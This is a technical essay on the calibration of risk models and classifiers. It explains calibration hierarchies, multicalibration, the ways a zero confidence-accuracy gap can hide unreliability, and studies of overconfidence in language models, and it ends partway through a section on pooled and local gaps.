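In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. Each level implies the ones before it. All four concern the predicted risk of a named event, not the confidence in a chosen answer.

**Mean calibration** means that the fixed-class gap is zero. Van Calster and colleagues consider it insufficient alone because a model that gives every patient the overall event rate would satisfy it. But that model is also moderately calibrated, and its fault is that it cannot distinguish one patient from another, so the example supports their point less than it seems to.

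**Weak calibration** also requires the predictions to be neither too extreme nor too moderate overall. The test is to fit the equation

logit(event probability) = a + b · logit(predicted risk)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A weakly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, usually because the model has fitted noise in its training data. In terms of bets, a maximum-likelihood fit gives 0 and 1 exactly when two bets break even: one with the same stake on every patient, and one with a stake equal to the logit of the predicted risk.

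**Moderate calibration** means that among patients with the same predicted risk, the event rate equals that risk. It is ordinary calibration applied to a fixed event. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients to show how it differs from weak calibration. Their model used the raw value of a biomarker where it should have used the logarithm. The calibration intercept and slope were perfect, but the calibration curve did not follow the diagonal.

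**Strong calibration** requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of predictor values. Van Calster and colleagues call this utopian because it needs a fully correct model. Even checking it is rarely feasible. In one of their simulations, four predictors with three values each produced 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained only one patient, so their observed rates could only be 0 or 1.

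### Why moderate calibration rules out harm

Van Calster and colleagues prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are not harmful, in a specific sense. Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is at least some threshold t. The threshold expresses how they weigh the two kinds of mistake: at t = 0.2, treating one patient who has the disease is worth treating four who don't. The value of the decisions is then

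Net Benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) · t / (1 − t)

A model is harmful at a threshold if its Net Benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or of treating no one.

The proof takes only a few lines. If the event rate among patients with predicted risk p really is p, treating them adds

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

per patient. This is negative when p is below t and never negative otherwise. The doctors therefore treat every group that adds to the Net Benefit and leave out every group that would reduce it. Neither treating everyone nor treating no one can do better.

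Mean calibration does not provide this protection. In case A from the comparison of the two gaps, a model predicts a risk of 0.9 for half of the patients and 0.1 for the rest, but the true rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so the fixed-class gap is zero. At a threshold of 0.2, doctors who follow the model treat only the first half, for a Net Benefit of 0.3125. Treating everyone gives 0.375, because the second half's true rate of 0.3 is also above the threshold.

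Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, found the same problem in larger simulations of 500,000 patients per setting. They made the predictions too extreme but kept the calibration intercept (computed with the slope fixed at 1) at zero, which also keeps the fixed-class gap at zero. With an event rate of 20%, the model was worse than treating everyone at some thresholds below 20% and worse than treating no one at some thresholds above 20%. Predictions that were too moderate were less useful than calibrated ones but never harmful.

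Weak calibration is not enough either. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a quarter of patients, 50% for half and 90% for the remaining quarter, and the true rates are 15%, 45% and 95%. The model is weakly calibrated, since its calibration intercept is 0 and its slope is 1. But if doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 12%, they leave the first quarter untreated, although the true risk in that group is 15%. They would do better to treat everyone.

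A moderately calibrated model may be harmless but still useless, like the one that gives every patient the event rate. The proof that moderate calibration prevents harm also assumes fixed event rates, but treatment is meant to change them, so the result applies more directly to a diagnosis than to a prognosis that guides treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because its use has not changed the distribution of the data.

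### Zero gaps within groups

Computer scientists use a similar set of conditions that also cover groups of people. Multiaccuracy requires mean calibration, which they call accuracy in expectation, within every group on a given list. Calibrated multiaccuracy also requires ordinary calibration across the whole population. Multicalibration, the most demanding condition, requires the event rate to match the prediction at every level within each listed group.

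Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, point out that older women generally have a higher risk of breast cancer, so a fair screening model should give correct risks within each age group rather than equal error rates across them. A multiaccurate model's average prediction for women over 60 equals their cancer rate. If the model is multicalibrated, 2% of the women over 60 with a predicted risk of 2% have cancer. This may not hold for a model with calibrated multiaccuracy, because errors among older women can cancel errors among younger women with the same predicted risk.

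All of these conditions, and the four medical ones, can be described by the stakes at which a bet on the event breaks even.

| Condition | What the stakes may depend on |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in expectation, mean calibration | Nothing; every case gets the same stake |
| Weak calibration | The logit of the prediction, in a straight line |
| Calibration, moderate calibration | The prediction, in any way |
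| Multiaccuracy | Membership of the listed groups |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | The prediction or the groups, but not combinations of them |
| Multicalibration | The prediction and the groups in combination |
| Strong calibration | All of the model's predictors, in any way |

In practice, researchers allow a small error τ. For multiaccuracy, this can permit large gaps in small groups, because the usual formula averages over the whole population and so weights each group's gap by the group's size. With τ = 0.01, a group containing 2% of the population can have a fixed-class gap of 0.5.

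Multiaccuracy can be weak even with no error allowed. Casacuberta and colleagues prove this with a construction that works for three symptoms, each present in half of all patients independently of the others. A patient has the disease if at least two symptoms are present. The model uses the same rule but treats the third symptom as present when it is absent and absent when it is present, and it always predicts either 0 or 1. The list contains every group definable from the first two symptoms.

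| First two symptoms | Share of patients | Disease rate | Average prediction | Share of predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One present | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Neither present | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fixed-class gap is zero in every listed group. But the model's confidence is always 100% and it is right only half the time, so its chosen-answer gap is 0.5. Half of the patients with a prediction of 1 have the disease, and so do half of those with a prediction of 0. The predictions therefore contain no information about the disease, and adjusting them cannot help. A doctor who looked only at the first symptom would be right 75% of the time.

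Casacuberta and colleagues also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that this weakness affects a very broad range of group lists. But 75% is the limit in such examples. If membership of some listed group predicts the outcome with accuracy A, we can guess "yes" with the probability that a multiaccurate model gives and be right at least 2A − 1 of the time. This guarantees 80% accuracy when A is 90%, but only 50%, the same as a coin toss, when A is 75%.

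In *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) strengthen multiaccuracy by requiring one more bet to break even in each group, with a stake equal to the predicted probability. They prove that this prevents overconfidence within groups, in the sense that the predictions cannot vary more than the true probabilities do. The three-symptom model fails this requirement because a bettor who follows it pays 1 for each ticket and wins only half the time.

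Adding ordinary calibration to multiaccuracy gives a stronger guarantee about accuracy. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that if a model has both properties, answering "yes" whenever its prediction exceeds 0.5 is at least as accurate as the best rule based on a single listed group, to within 2τ. Calibration alone does not guarantee this, because a model that predicts 0.5 for everyone is calibrated when half of the patients have the disease. Multiaccuracy rules that model out because 75% of patients with the first symptom have the disease, so their average prediction must be 0.75. Calibration then ensures that predictions away from 0.5 are informative, unlike those of the three-symptom model.

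## How can a classifier with a zero gap still be unreliable?

When the gap is zero, a classifier makes as many errors in total as its confidences imply, but the gap doesn't determine which predictions are wrong. Each of the five classifiers below has a gap of zero or negligibly close to it, yet would mislead someone who relied on its individual confidences. ECE detects only some of these failures.

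### Reversed confidence

Suppose a classifier gives half of its answers a confidence of 1/4 and the other half a confidence of 3/4. The answers at 1/4 are right three quarters of the time, and the answers at 3/4 are right only one quarter of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 1/2, so the gap is zero. But ECE is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 1/2, which shows that the confidences are badly calibrated.

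Afrin and Shihab use this construction in a proof about models that judge other models' answers. The judge's scores are calibrated on one task. On another task it gives the same scores equally often, but high-scoring answers are now correct as often as low-scoring ones were on the first task, and vice versa. On each task, half of the answers are correct and the judge's mean score is 1/2, so the change doesn't show up in the accuracy or in the gap between mean score and accuracy.

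That zero gap is a fixed-class gap for the event "this answer is correct". If the scores were turned into verdicts, with an answer called wrong when its score is below 1/2 and right otherwise, every verdict would have a confidence of 3/4 but only a quarter would be right, so the chosen-answer gap would be 0.5. A chosen answer can have a confidence of 1/4 only if there are at least four options or a language model states its own percentage. A classifier with two options can still fail severely. If a third of its answers have a confidence of 1 and are wrong, and the rest have a confidence of 1/2 and are right, the gap is zero and ECE is 2/3.

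In the reversed example, selecting only the high-confidence answers keeps the less accurate half. AUROC is 0.25, below the 0.5 of random ordering. Afrin and Shihab prove that strictly increasing adjustments to the scores don't change AUROC, so temperature scaling cannot correct the order. It can move the judge's two scores closer to 1/2, but the true rates stay at 3/4 and 1/4, so ECE only falls from 1/2 toward 1/4.

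### A threshold on confidence

Many companies accept a classifier's high-confidence answers automatically and send the rest to a person. The earlier classifier, with a zero gap and an ECE of 0.10, gives 500 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 400 are right, and 500 at 0.6, of which 350 are right. A company that automatically accepts only the answers at 0.9 expects 50 errors among them and gets 100. The gap is zero because underconfidence at 0.6 offsets overconfidence at 0.9, but the company accepts only the overconfident answers.

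The ECE of 0.10 shows that there is a problem, but not where. A classifier with the opposite errors has the same gap and the same ECE:

| Right at 0.9 | Right at 0.6 | Gap | ECE | Expected errors among accepted answers | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 500 | 350 of 500 | 0 | 0.10 | 50 | 100 |
| 500 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 0 | 0.10 | 50 | 0 |

ECE does limit how bad the surprise can be. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, define a related measure, the cutoff calibration error. For every interval of confidence, they add up confidence minus correctness over the answers in that interval and divide by the total number of answers. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute value that any interval gives. The interval from 0 to 1 gives the absolute gap, so

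|gap| ≤ cutoff calibration error ≤ ECE

The gap among the accepted answers is at most the cutoff calibration error divided by the share of answers accepted. In the first row of the table, this limit is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10, which equals the excess error rate the company sees.

We can also derive a limit from ECE. When the gap is zero, the overconfident part is half of ECE, so

excess error rate among accepted answers ≤ ECE / (2 × share accepted)

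A low expected calibration error (ECE) only weakly limits the error rate among accepted answers when the confidence threshold is strict. If a classifier has a zero gap and an ECE of 0.02, and the threshold accepts 5% of its answers, the error rate among those answers can be 20 percentage points higher than their confidence implies.

The extra errors can turn an expected profit into a loss. Suppose the company earns $1 for each right answer it accepts and loses $6 for each wrong one, so that accepting is profitable only if more than 6/7 of the answers are right. At a confidence of 0.9, it expects 50 errors in 500 answers and a profit of $150. With 100 errors it loses $200, and it would have done better to send all 500 to a person. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) use "swap regret" for what a decision maker could have gained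 by replacing one action with another. They cite a result that predictions are calibrated if and only if everyone who acts on them as true probabilities has zero swap regret, whatever the payoffs. With a calibrated classifier, the company therefore could not have done better by sending all the answers it accepted to a person.

The company could also check the accepted answers directly. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a running total. If the target error rate is 10%, each accepted right answer subtracts 0.1 and each accepted wrong answer adds 0.9, and the expected total must not be above zero. Here the 400 right answers subtract 40 and the 100 wrong ones add 90, so the total is 50, which means 50 more errors than the target allows. Because the total can rise or fall as the threshold moves, the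 most permissive threshold that passes on a sample may still let through too many errors on new cases.

### The same confidence for every answer

Suppose a classifier gets 750 of 1,000 answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.75. The gap and ECE are both zero, and the classifier is calibrated by definition. But its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. Every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so AUROC is 0.5. Valdenegro-Toro describes such cases as ways to "cheat" calibration.

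This classifier is calibrated but lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. A classifier can also discriminate well without being calibrated. For example, another classifier might also get 750 of 1,000 answers right, but give every right answer a confidence of 0.8 and every wrong answer 0.6.

| | Gap | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
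| 0.75 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| 0.8 if right, 0.6 if wrong | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.12 |

With the second classifier, a user can remove all the errors by rejecting every answer with confidence below 0.7. The first classifier has the better ECE even though its confidences are useless, while the second has the better Brier score.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, used the constant-confidence classifier to test how researchers report calibration. Their "mean replacement recalibration" measures a model's accuracy on held-out data and uses it as the confidence for every later answer, without changing the answers. They applied it to a vision transformer image classifier on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 10,000 images to estimate accuracy and 40,000 to test the result.

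| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 85.14% | 0.0942 | 0.6535 | 0.2273 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.0259 | 0.5683 | 0.2195 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.0018 | 1.4466 | 0.2751 |

Judged only by accuracy and ECE, mean replacement looks far better than temperature scaling. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little beyond these two metrics, including work on training methods, combining several networks, and language models. They do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed. They recommend reporting log loss or the Brier score alongside any calibration error, and choosing a calibration error that matches the loss. They also want calibration plots to show how the confidences are distributed, which would reveal a model that gives every prediction the same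 confidence.

The jump in log loss overstates the harm done by constant confidence itself. Log loss requires a probability for every class, so Chidambaram and Ge divided the leftover 15% equally among the other 999 classes. This adds ln(999) to the loss on each wrong answer, which accounts for about 1.03 of the average loss of 1.45. AUROC does not depend on the leftover probabilities, so it isolates the information lost by making confidence constant.

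Chidambaram and Ge also warn against calculating the Brier score from confidence and correctness alone. With 1,000 classes, a classifier that is always wrong at a confidence just above 1/1,000 has a gap and an ECE of about 0.001. Its Brier score calculated this way is about one millionth, but its Brier score over all classes is close to 1, which is very poor.

Nearly constant confidence also occurs without anyone trying to cheat. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, to identify the food in 100 photographs and state its confidence, then repeated this with 18 kinds and degrees of image damage. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout. On heavily downsampled photographs it was right 92% of the time, so the gap was at most five percentage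 points, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.50, compared with 0.95 for the probabilities it gave to the words of its answers. Both AUROCs are rough because the model made only about eight errors in that condition, but stated confidence also did worse than the probabilities in most of the other conditions.

Training methods that improve calibration can also weaken discrimination. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found that many of these methods reduce overconfidence mainly by aligning average confidence with accuracy. One of them, mixup, trains a network on blends of pairs of images. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, mixup reduced ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, but AUROC fell from 90.8% to 86.9%. The drop in AUROC depends on the method and the data. Another method, focal loss, reduced ECE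 to 1.60% on the same network with almost no change in AUROC. On ImageNet, none of the three methods tested lowered AUROC by more than about one point.

### Groups with opposite errors

Suppose a classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Half of the questions are about law, where it is right 90% of the time, and half are about medicine, where it is right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the gap and ECE are zero, even though the classifier is underconfident on law and overconfident on medicine. No choice of confidence bins can separate the two groups, because every answer has the same confidence.

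AUROC is 0.5 here only because the example uses a single confidence level. A classifier with good discrimination can have the same problem. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated model that assigns some patients a cancer risk of 0.6. Sixty percent of these patients have cancer, but they could be a mix of one group in which everyone has it and another in which 20% do.

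They measure this problem with the "grouping loss". For the Brier score, it is the average squared difference between each case's true probability and the average outcome among cases with the same score. If law and medicine are the only relevant difference between the questions, the Brier score splits as follows:

| | Calibration term | Grouping loss | Unavoidable part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
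| 90% in law, 70% in medicine | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 80% in both | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The total is the same in both rows, so the Brier score cannot reveal the groups either. No other measure that uses only confidence and correctness can reveal them, because the two classifiers produce the same mix of confidences and outcomes. To find the groups, an analyst needs information about the cases themselves. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide cases with similar scores into regions by their features and compare outcomes across regions, which gives a lower limit on the grouping loss. They found grouping loss in existing image and language models, especially on data unlike the training data.

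Hidden groups can reduce earnings even though decisions based on a calibrated classifier are never worse than accepting everything or nothing. If a right answer earns $1 and a wrong one costs $3, accepting all 1,000 answers earns $200, while accepting only the 500 law answers earns $300. Recalibration cannot recover the $100 difference, because all the answers have the same confidence. More generally, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, separate the loss due to miscalibration, which recalibration can remove, from the loss due to grouping, which requires further changes to the model.

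When the groups are known, computing the gap for each one is a good check. The gap is −0.1 for the law questions and 0.1 for the medical ones. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports gaps by ethnicity and education, ranging from 0.017 to 0.116, for a classifier of survey responses. These gaps are all positive, so they do not cancel. But if someone lowered every confidence by the overall gap, the overall gap would be zero and the smallest and largest group gaps would still differ by almost ten percentage points. The classifier would then be overconfident on some groups and underconfident on others.

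Multicalibration rules out this failure for a chosen list of groups by requiring calibration within each one. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) suggests grouping questions by topic, so that the predicted chance of a false answer is accurate on average across medical questions, for example. Groups left off the list get no such guarantee.

In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for such groups automatically. They train a network to place cases with similar calibration errors close together, then average the signed errors of neighbouring cases. They tested 12 language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst group was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error on held-out data. Those groups contained 41% of the test cases on average.

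### A rare, near-certain mistake

A classifier that gives 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 900 right is calibrated. If the confidence of one wrong answer rises to 0.9999 and nothing else changes, the gap rises from 0 to about 0.0001. ECE becomes about 0.002 if the two confidence levels are in separate bins, or 0.0001 if they share one. Both the gap and ECE are still close to zero, but a person who skips checking answers above 0.999 would miss an error that should happen only once in 10,000 answers at that confidence.

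Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose a measure that gives such mistakes more weight, the Calibrated Size Ratio:

CSR = (1/n) Σ 1 / (1 − cᵢ), summed over the wrong answers

A mistake at 0.9 confidence counts as 10, because a calibrated classifier makes one mistake in every 10 answers at that confidence. By the same rule, a mistake at 0.9999 counts as 10,000. The ratio is the sum of these counts divided by the number of answers, and it is 1 for a calibrated classifier. It estimates how many times more answers a calibrated classifier would have to give to make the observed mistakes. In the example, the ratio is 100 × 10 / 1,000 = 1 before the change and (99 × 10 + 10,000) / 1,000 = 10.99 after it.

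Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that a tiny ECE is compatible with any ratio, however large, as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake:

1. Set one wrong answer aside and choose the other confidences so that confidence equals accuracy in every bin.
2. Give the remaining answer a confidence of 1 − δ, where δ is a small positive number. It adds (1 − δ)/n to ECE, so ECE is below 1/n.
3. The same answer adds 1/(nδ) to the ratio. To exceed any chosen bound Λ, make δ smaller than 1/(nΛ).

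A full proof also has to lower any confidence of exactly 1 slightly, since the ratio requires confidences below 1. Even after this change, ECE and the absolute gap both stay under 1/n.

The ratio is closely related to the gap. Subtracting 1 from it gives

CSR − 1 = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − aᵢ) / (1 − cᵢ)

which is the formula for the gap with each case weighted by 1/(1 − cᵢ). Errors at different confidence levels can therefore still cancel. With half of the answers at 0.9 and half at 0.6, accuracies of 88% and 68% give a ratio of exactly 1. A constant confidence equal to accuracy also gives 1, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues recommend a second measure, the share of total confidence that falls on right answers. It equals ordinary accuracy when confidence is constant and rises when right answers have higher confidences than wrong ones.

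A single mistake can also make the ratio look more alarming than it should. Martin-Maroto and colleagues judge the ratio's size with a normal approximation, which works badly when mistakes among near-certain answers are rare. If 1,000 answers all have a confidence of 0.9999 and one is wrong, the ratio is 10. The approximation gives a calibrated classifier about a 0.2% chance of making at least one mistake, but the actual chance is about 9.5%. They acknowledge that they have not studied the approximation in detail for small samples.

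Their experiments show that isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, can produce such mistakes. They trained classifiers on 15 datasets and recalibrated them with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, and with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve. The ratio was more than three standard deviations above 1 on 10 datasets after isotonic regression, on 2 without recalibration and on none after Platt scaling. If all the highest-scoring cases in the data used for fitting are positive, isotonic regression gives similar new cases a probability of exactly 1, even though some of them may be negative.

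### Which failures are peculiar to the gap?

The table compares the gap with four other measures on the five examples. The Brier scores use confidence and correctness only.

| Example | Gap | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed confidence | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.438 | 1.67 |
| Threshold at 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.195 | 1.38 |
| Constant confidence | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 1 |
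| Hidden groups | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 1 |
| One mistake at 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 10.99 |

Only reversed confidence and the threshold failure occur because errors at different confidence levels cancel out in the gap. ECE prevents this cancellation when its bins keep those levels separate, and neither failure can occur with a calibrated classifier.

Unlike in the other cases, the classifiers with constant confidence and hidden groups are calibrated. A better calibration measure would not help, because any measure that is zero for every calibrated classifier is zero for these too. AUROC can be used to detect constant confidence, but detecting hidden groups requires information about the cases.

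A rare mistake that a classifier makes with near certainty barely changes the gap, ECE or the Brier score, because one answer among n can change each of them by only about 1/n. Log loss and the Calibrated Size Ratio have no such limit.

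## How often do errors cancel in real systems?

In most published tests of language models, errors cancel very little. A model usually errs in the same direction at nearly every confidence level, so its absolute gap is close to its ECE. The main exceptions are models that are well calibrated and test sets that mix easy cases with hard ones.

ECE is the sum of the overconfident and underconfident parts that Berta and colleagues define, and the gap is the overconfident part minus the underconfident part. If a study reports both ECE and the gap, we can therefore check whether errors cancel.

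### Errors in one direction

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions about images, and asked for a confidence percentage with each answer. Claude Sonnet 5 had a gap of 10.1 percentage points and an ECE of 0.108, so overconfidence accounts for about 0.105 of that ECE and underconfidence for less than 0.004. All eight models were overconfident on average, and the largest gap was 59.6 points.

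Weaker models can do even worse. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. One model, Gemma-3-4B, got 15.7% of its answers right and had an ECE of 0.783. If the 78-point gap is Gemma's, as seems likely from these figures, almost none of its errors cancelled.

In studies that use a single confidence level, errors cannot cancel, because the absolute gap and ECE are equal by definition. For example, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. The resulting gap of 0.51 to 0.86 is strong evidence of overconfidence but no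 evidence about how often errors cancel.

Very high or very low accuracy also limits how much the errors can cancel. At a confidence level with accuracy r, confidence can be too high by at most 1 − r and too low by at most r. Averaged over all levels, overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate and underconfidence cannot exceed the accuracy. For a model that gets 97% of its answers right, ECE can therefore be at most 0.06 larger than the absolute gap.

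The gap and ECE also moved together in one experiment. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models every option of multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own answer or as the user's, and asked how likely each option was to be correct. One option in four was correct either way, so any change in average confidence changed the gap by the same amount (here a fixed-class gap for "this answer is correct"). When the models stated percentages, attributing the answer to the model rather than the user raised average confidence by 0.015 to 0.354, and ECE changed by the same amount to within 0.007.

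The match was worse when confidence came from the probability of the word "true". For Qwen3 4B, average confidence rose by 0.164, but ECE rose by only 0.002. We can't tell from these averages whether the gap went from about −0.08 to 0.08, which would leave its absolute value unchanged, or the amount of cancellation changed.

One-sided errors can also be underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions in four categories and computed the same signed gap. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four, so its errors did not cancel between categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and on recalling words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Several of the better models were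 also underconfident on these questions, because they stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but were right more often than that.

### LifeEval

The LifeEval questions of Michael and colleagues, about people's age at death, give a cleaner view of cancellation because each guess has a known probability of being right. The allowed error r is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For a guess of k, the life tables give the probability

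P = Σ (chance of surviving to age i) × (chance of dying at age i), for i from k − r to k + r

where both chances depend on sex, and the first also on the person's current age. Changing r makes the question harder or easier without changing the subject.

The last column of the table is the slope from a regression of overconfidence on difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the success probability of the best possible guess. A slope of 1 means overconfidence rises point for point with difficulty, as it would if a model's confidence were the same every time.

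| Model | Gap | ECE | Overconfident part | Underconfident part | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0 | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o | 0.052 | 0.085 | 0.069 | 0.016 | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.042 | 0.063 | 0.011 | 0.052 | 0.327 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | −0.014 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.180 |
| GPT-o3 | −0.001 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.189 |

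Claude Haiku 3's confidence-accuracy gap accounts for its whole ECE, so none of its errors cancelled. GPT-o3's mean confidence was 54.1% and its accuracy was 54.2%, so its overconfidence and underconfidence cancelled almost completely, but each amounted to only about 0.015.

Haiku was probably underconfident on some questions, even though its underconfident part is zero. A slope of 0.996 implies that its confidence stayed near 80% whether the allowed error was one year or twenty. With 20 years allowed, guesses are right about 92% of the time, which would make Haiku underconfident on those questions by around ten points. Those answers have the same confidence level as its very overconfident answers to the one-year questions, so the opposite errors cancel in ECE, just as they do in the gap.

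GPT-o3's result may partly reflect recall of the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check the answers for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in half of GPT-o3's answers. On the 36 questions where it found no evidence, GPT-o3's stated probabilities averaged 45.7%, compared with a true average of 42.1%, and its ECE was 0.050. The 3.6-point difference between the averages accounts for most of the ECE in this smaller sample.

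### The hard-easy effect and the mix of questions

Across all eleven models, average confidence on the one-year questions was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. On the 20-year questions, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, in which people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues trace it to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's work in 1977.

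They favour regression to the mean as the explanation, in which difficulty affects accuracy directly but affects confidence only through a noisy impression of how hard the question is. Confidence therefore changes less than accuracy. In LifeEval, accuracy rises by 82.4 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while confidence rises by only 46.3, or 0.56 points per point of accuracy. If confidence rises linearly with accuracy between these extremes, the gap is zero where accuracy is about 66%.

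An examiner could therefore bring the gap to zero just by choosing the questions. This would happen for a model with these averages if 32% of the questions allowed an error of one year and 68% allowed twenty. Its ECE would still be about 0.16, provided that the two kinds of answer fell into separate bins.

The effect isn't always a sign of miscalibration. A calibrated classifier that gives hard and easy questions the same confidence, as the earlier one did with law and medicine, will be overconfident on the hard ones. Psychologists have also long disputed how much of the effect in people comes from how researchers analyze the data or select questions. These objections apply less to LifeEval, because the question gives the allowed error and the difficulty comes from the life tables, not the models' results.

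The other question sets in the study show a similar pattern, though their subjects differ as well as their difficulty. These are averages over the eleven models, calculated from the results for each model:

| Question set | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic puzzles | 86 | 84.0% | 58.6% | 25.5 |
| HaluEval (supplied answers, fixed-class gap) | 1,790 | 68.9% | 52.1% | 16.8 |
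| BoolQ true-or-false questions | 2,503 | 92.4% | 82.0% | 10.5 |
| LifeEval | 751 | 60.6% | 53.4% | 7.2 |
| SciQ science questions | 995 | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5.2 |
| SAT reading questions | 173 | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12.4 |

Weighting the rows above by their number of questions gives an average confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 72%. Both are lower than the study's headline figures of 88% and 79%, but the gap is the same 9 points. The gap depends heavily on which questions are included. Without HaluEval it falls to about 6 points, and in a test with two SAT questions for every LSAT question it would be almost zero. ECE might miss much of the error in such a test, because the models' average confidence is nearly the same on the SAT and LSAT questions.

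How hard a task is also depends on the model. Four of the eleven models solved at least 95% of the LSAT puzzles, and their gaps ranged from −15.0 to 4.4 points. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%, with gaps of 26 to 55 points.

Other work finds an effect in the same direction. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) reports that average ECE rises from 0.110 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 0.632 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and that its LLaMA models are severely overconfident there. Hobor and colleagues cite an earlier finding that large models show the human pattern while small ones are overconfident throughout. If so, pooled gaps will hide more miscalibration in large models.

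### Small pooled gaps and large local ones

Two audits from 2026 report small pooled gaps with much larger ones underneath, but for different reasons.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* tests Laya, the small model for business decisions, on 1,065 synthetic questions. "Gap" there has the meaning used here, although a right answer is one that matches a label written by another language model. The pooled gap of 0.027 comes with a pooled ECE of 0.073, so the overconfident part is 0.050 and the underconfident part 0.023. Splitting the questions by type gives:

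| Question type | Questions | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among 3–5 options | 681 | −0.054 | 0.054 |
| Choice among 11 or more options | 270 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Score with 3–5 levels | 89 | 0.083 | 0.137 |
| Yes or no | 25 | −0.117 | 0.154 |

The errors really do cancel here, which makes the pooled gap misleading to act on. Most of the questions are of a type on which Laya is already underconfident, yet the positive pooled gap suggests lowering every confidence. In the study, fitting one temperature to all the questions raised ECE to 0.173.

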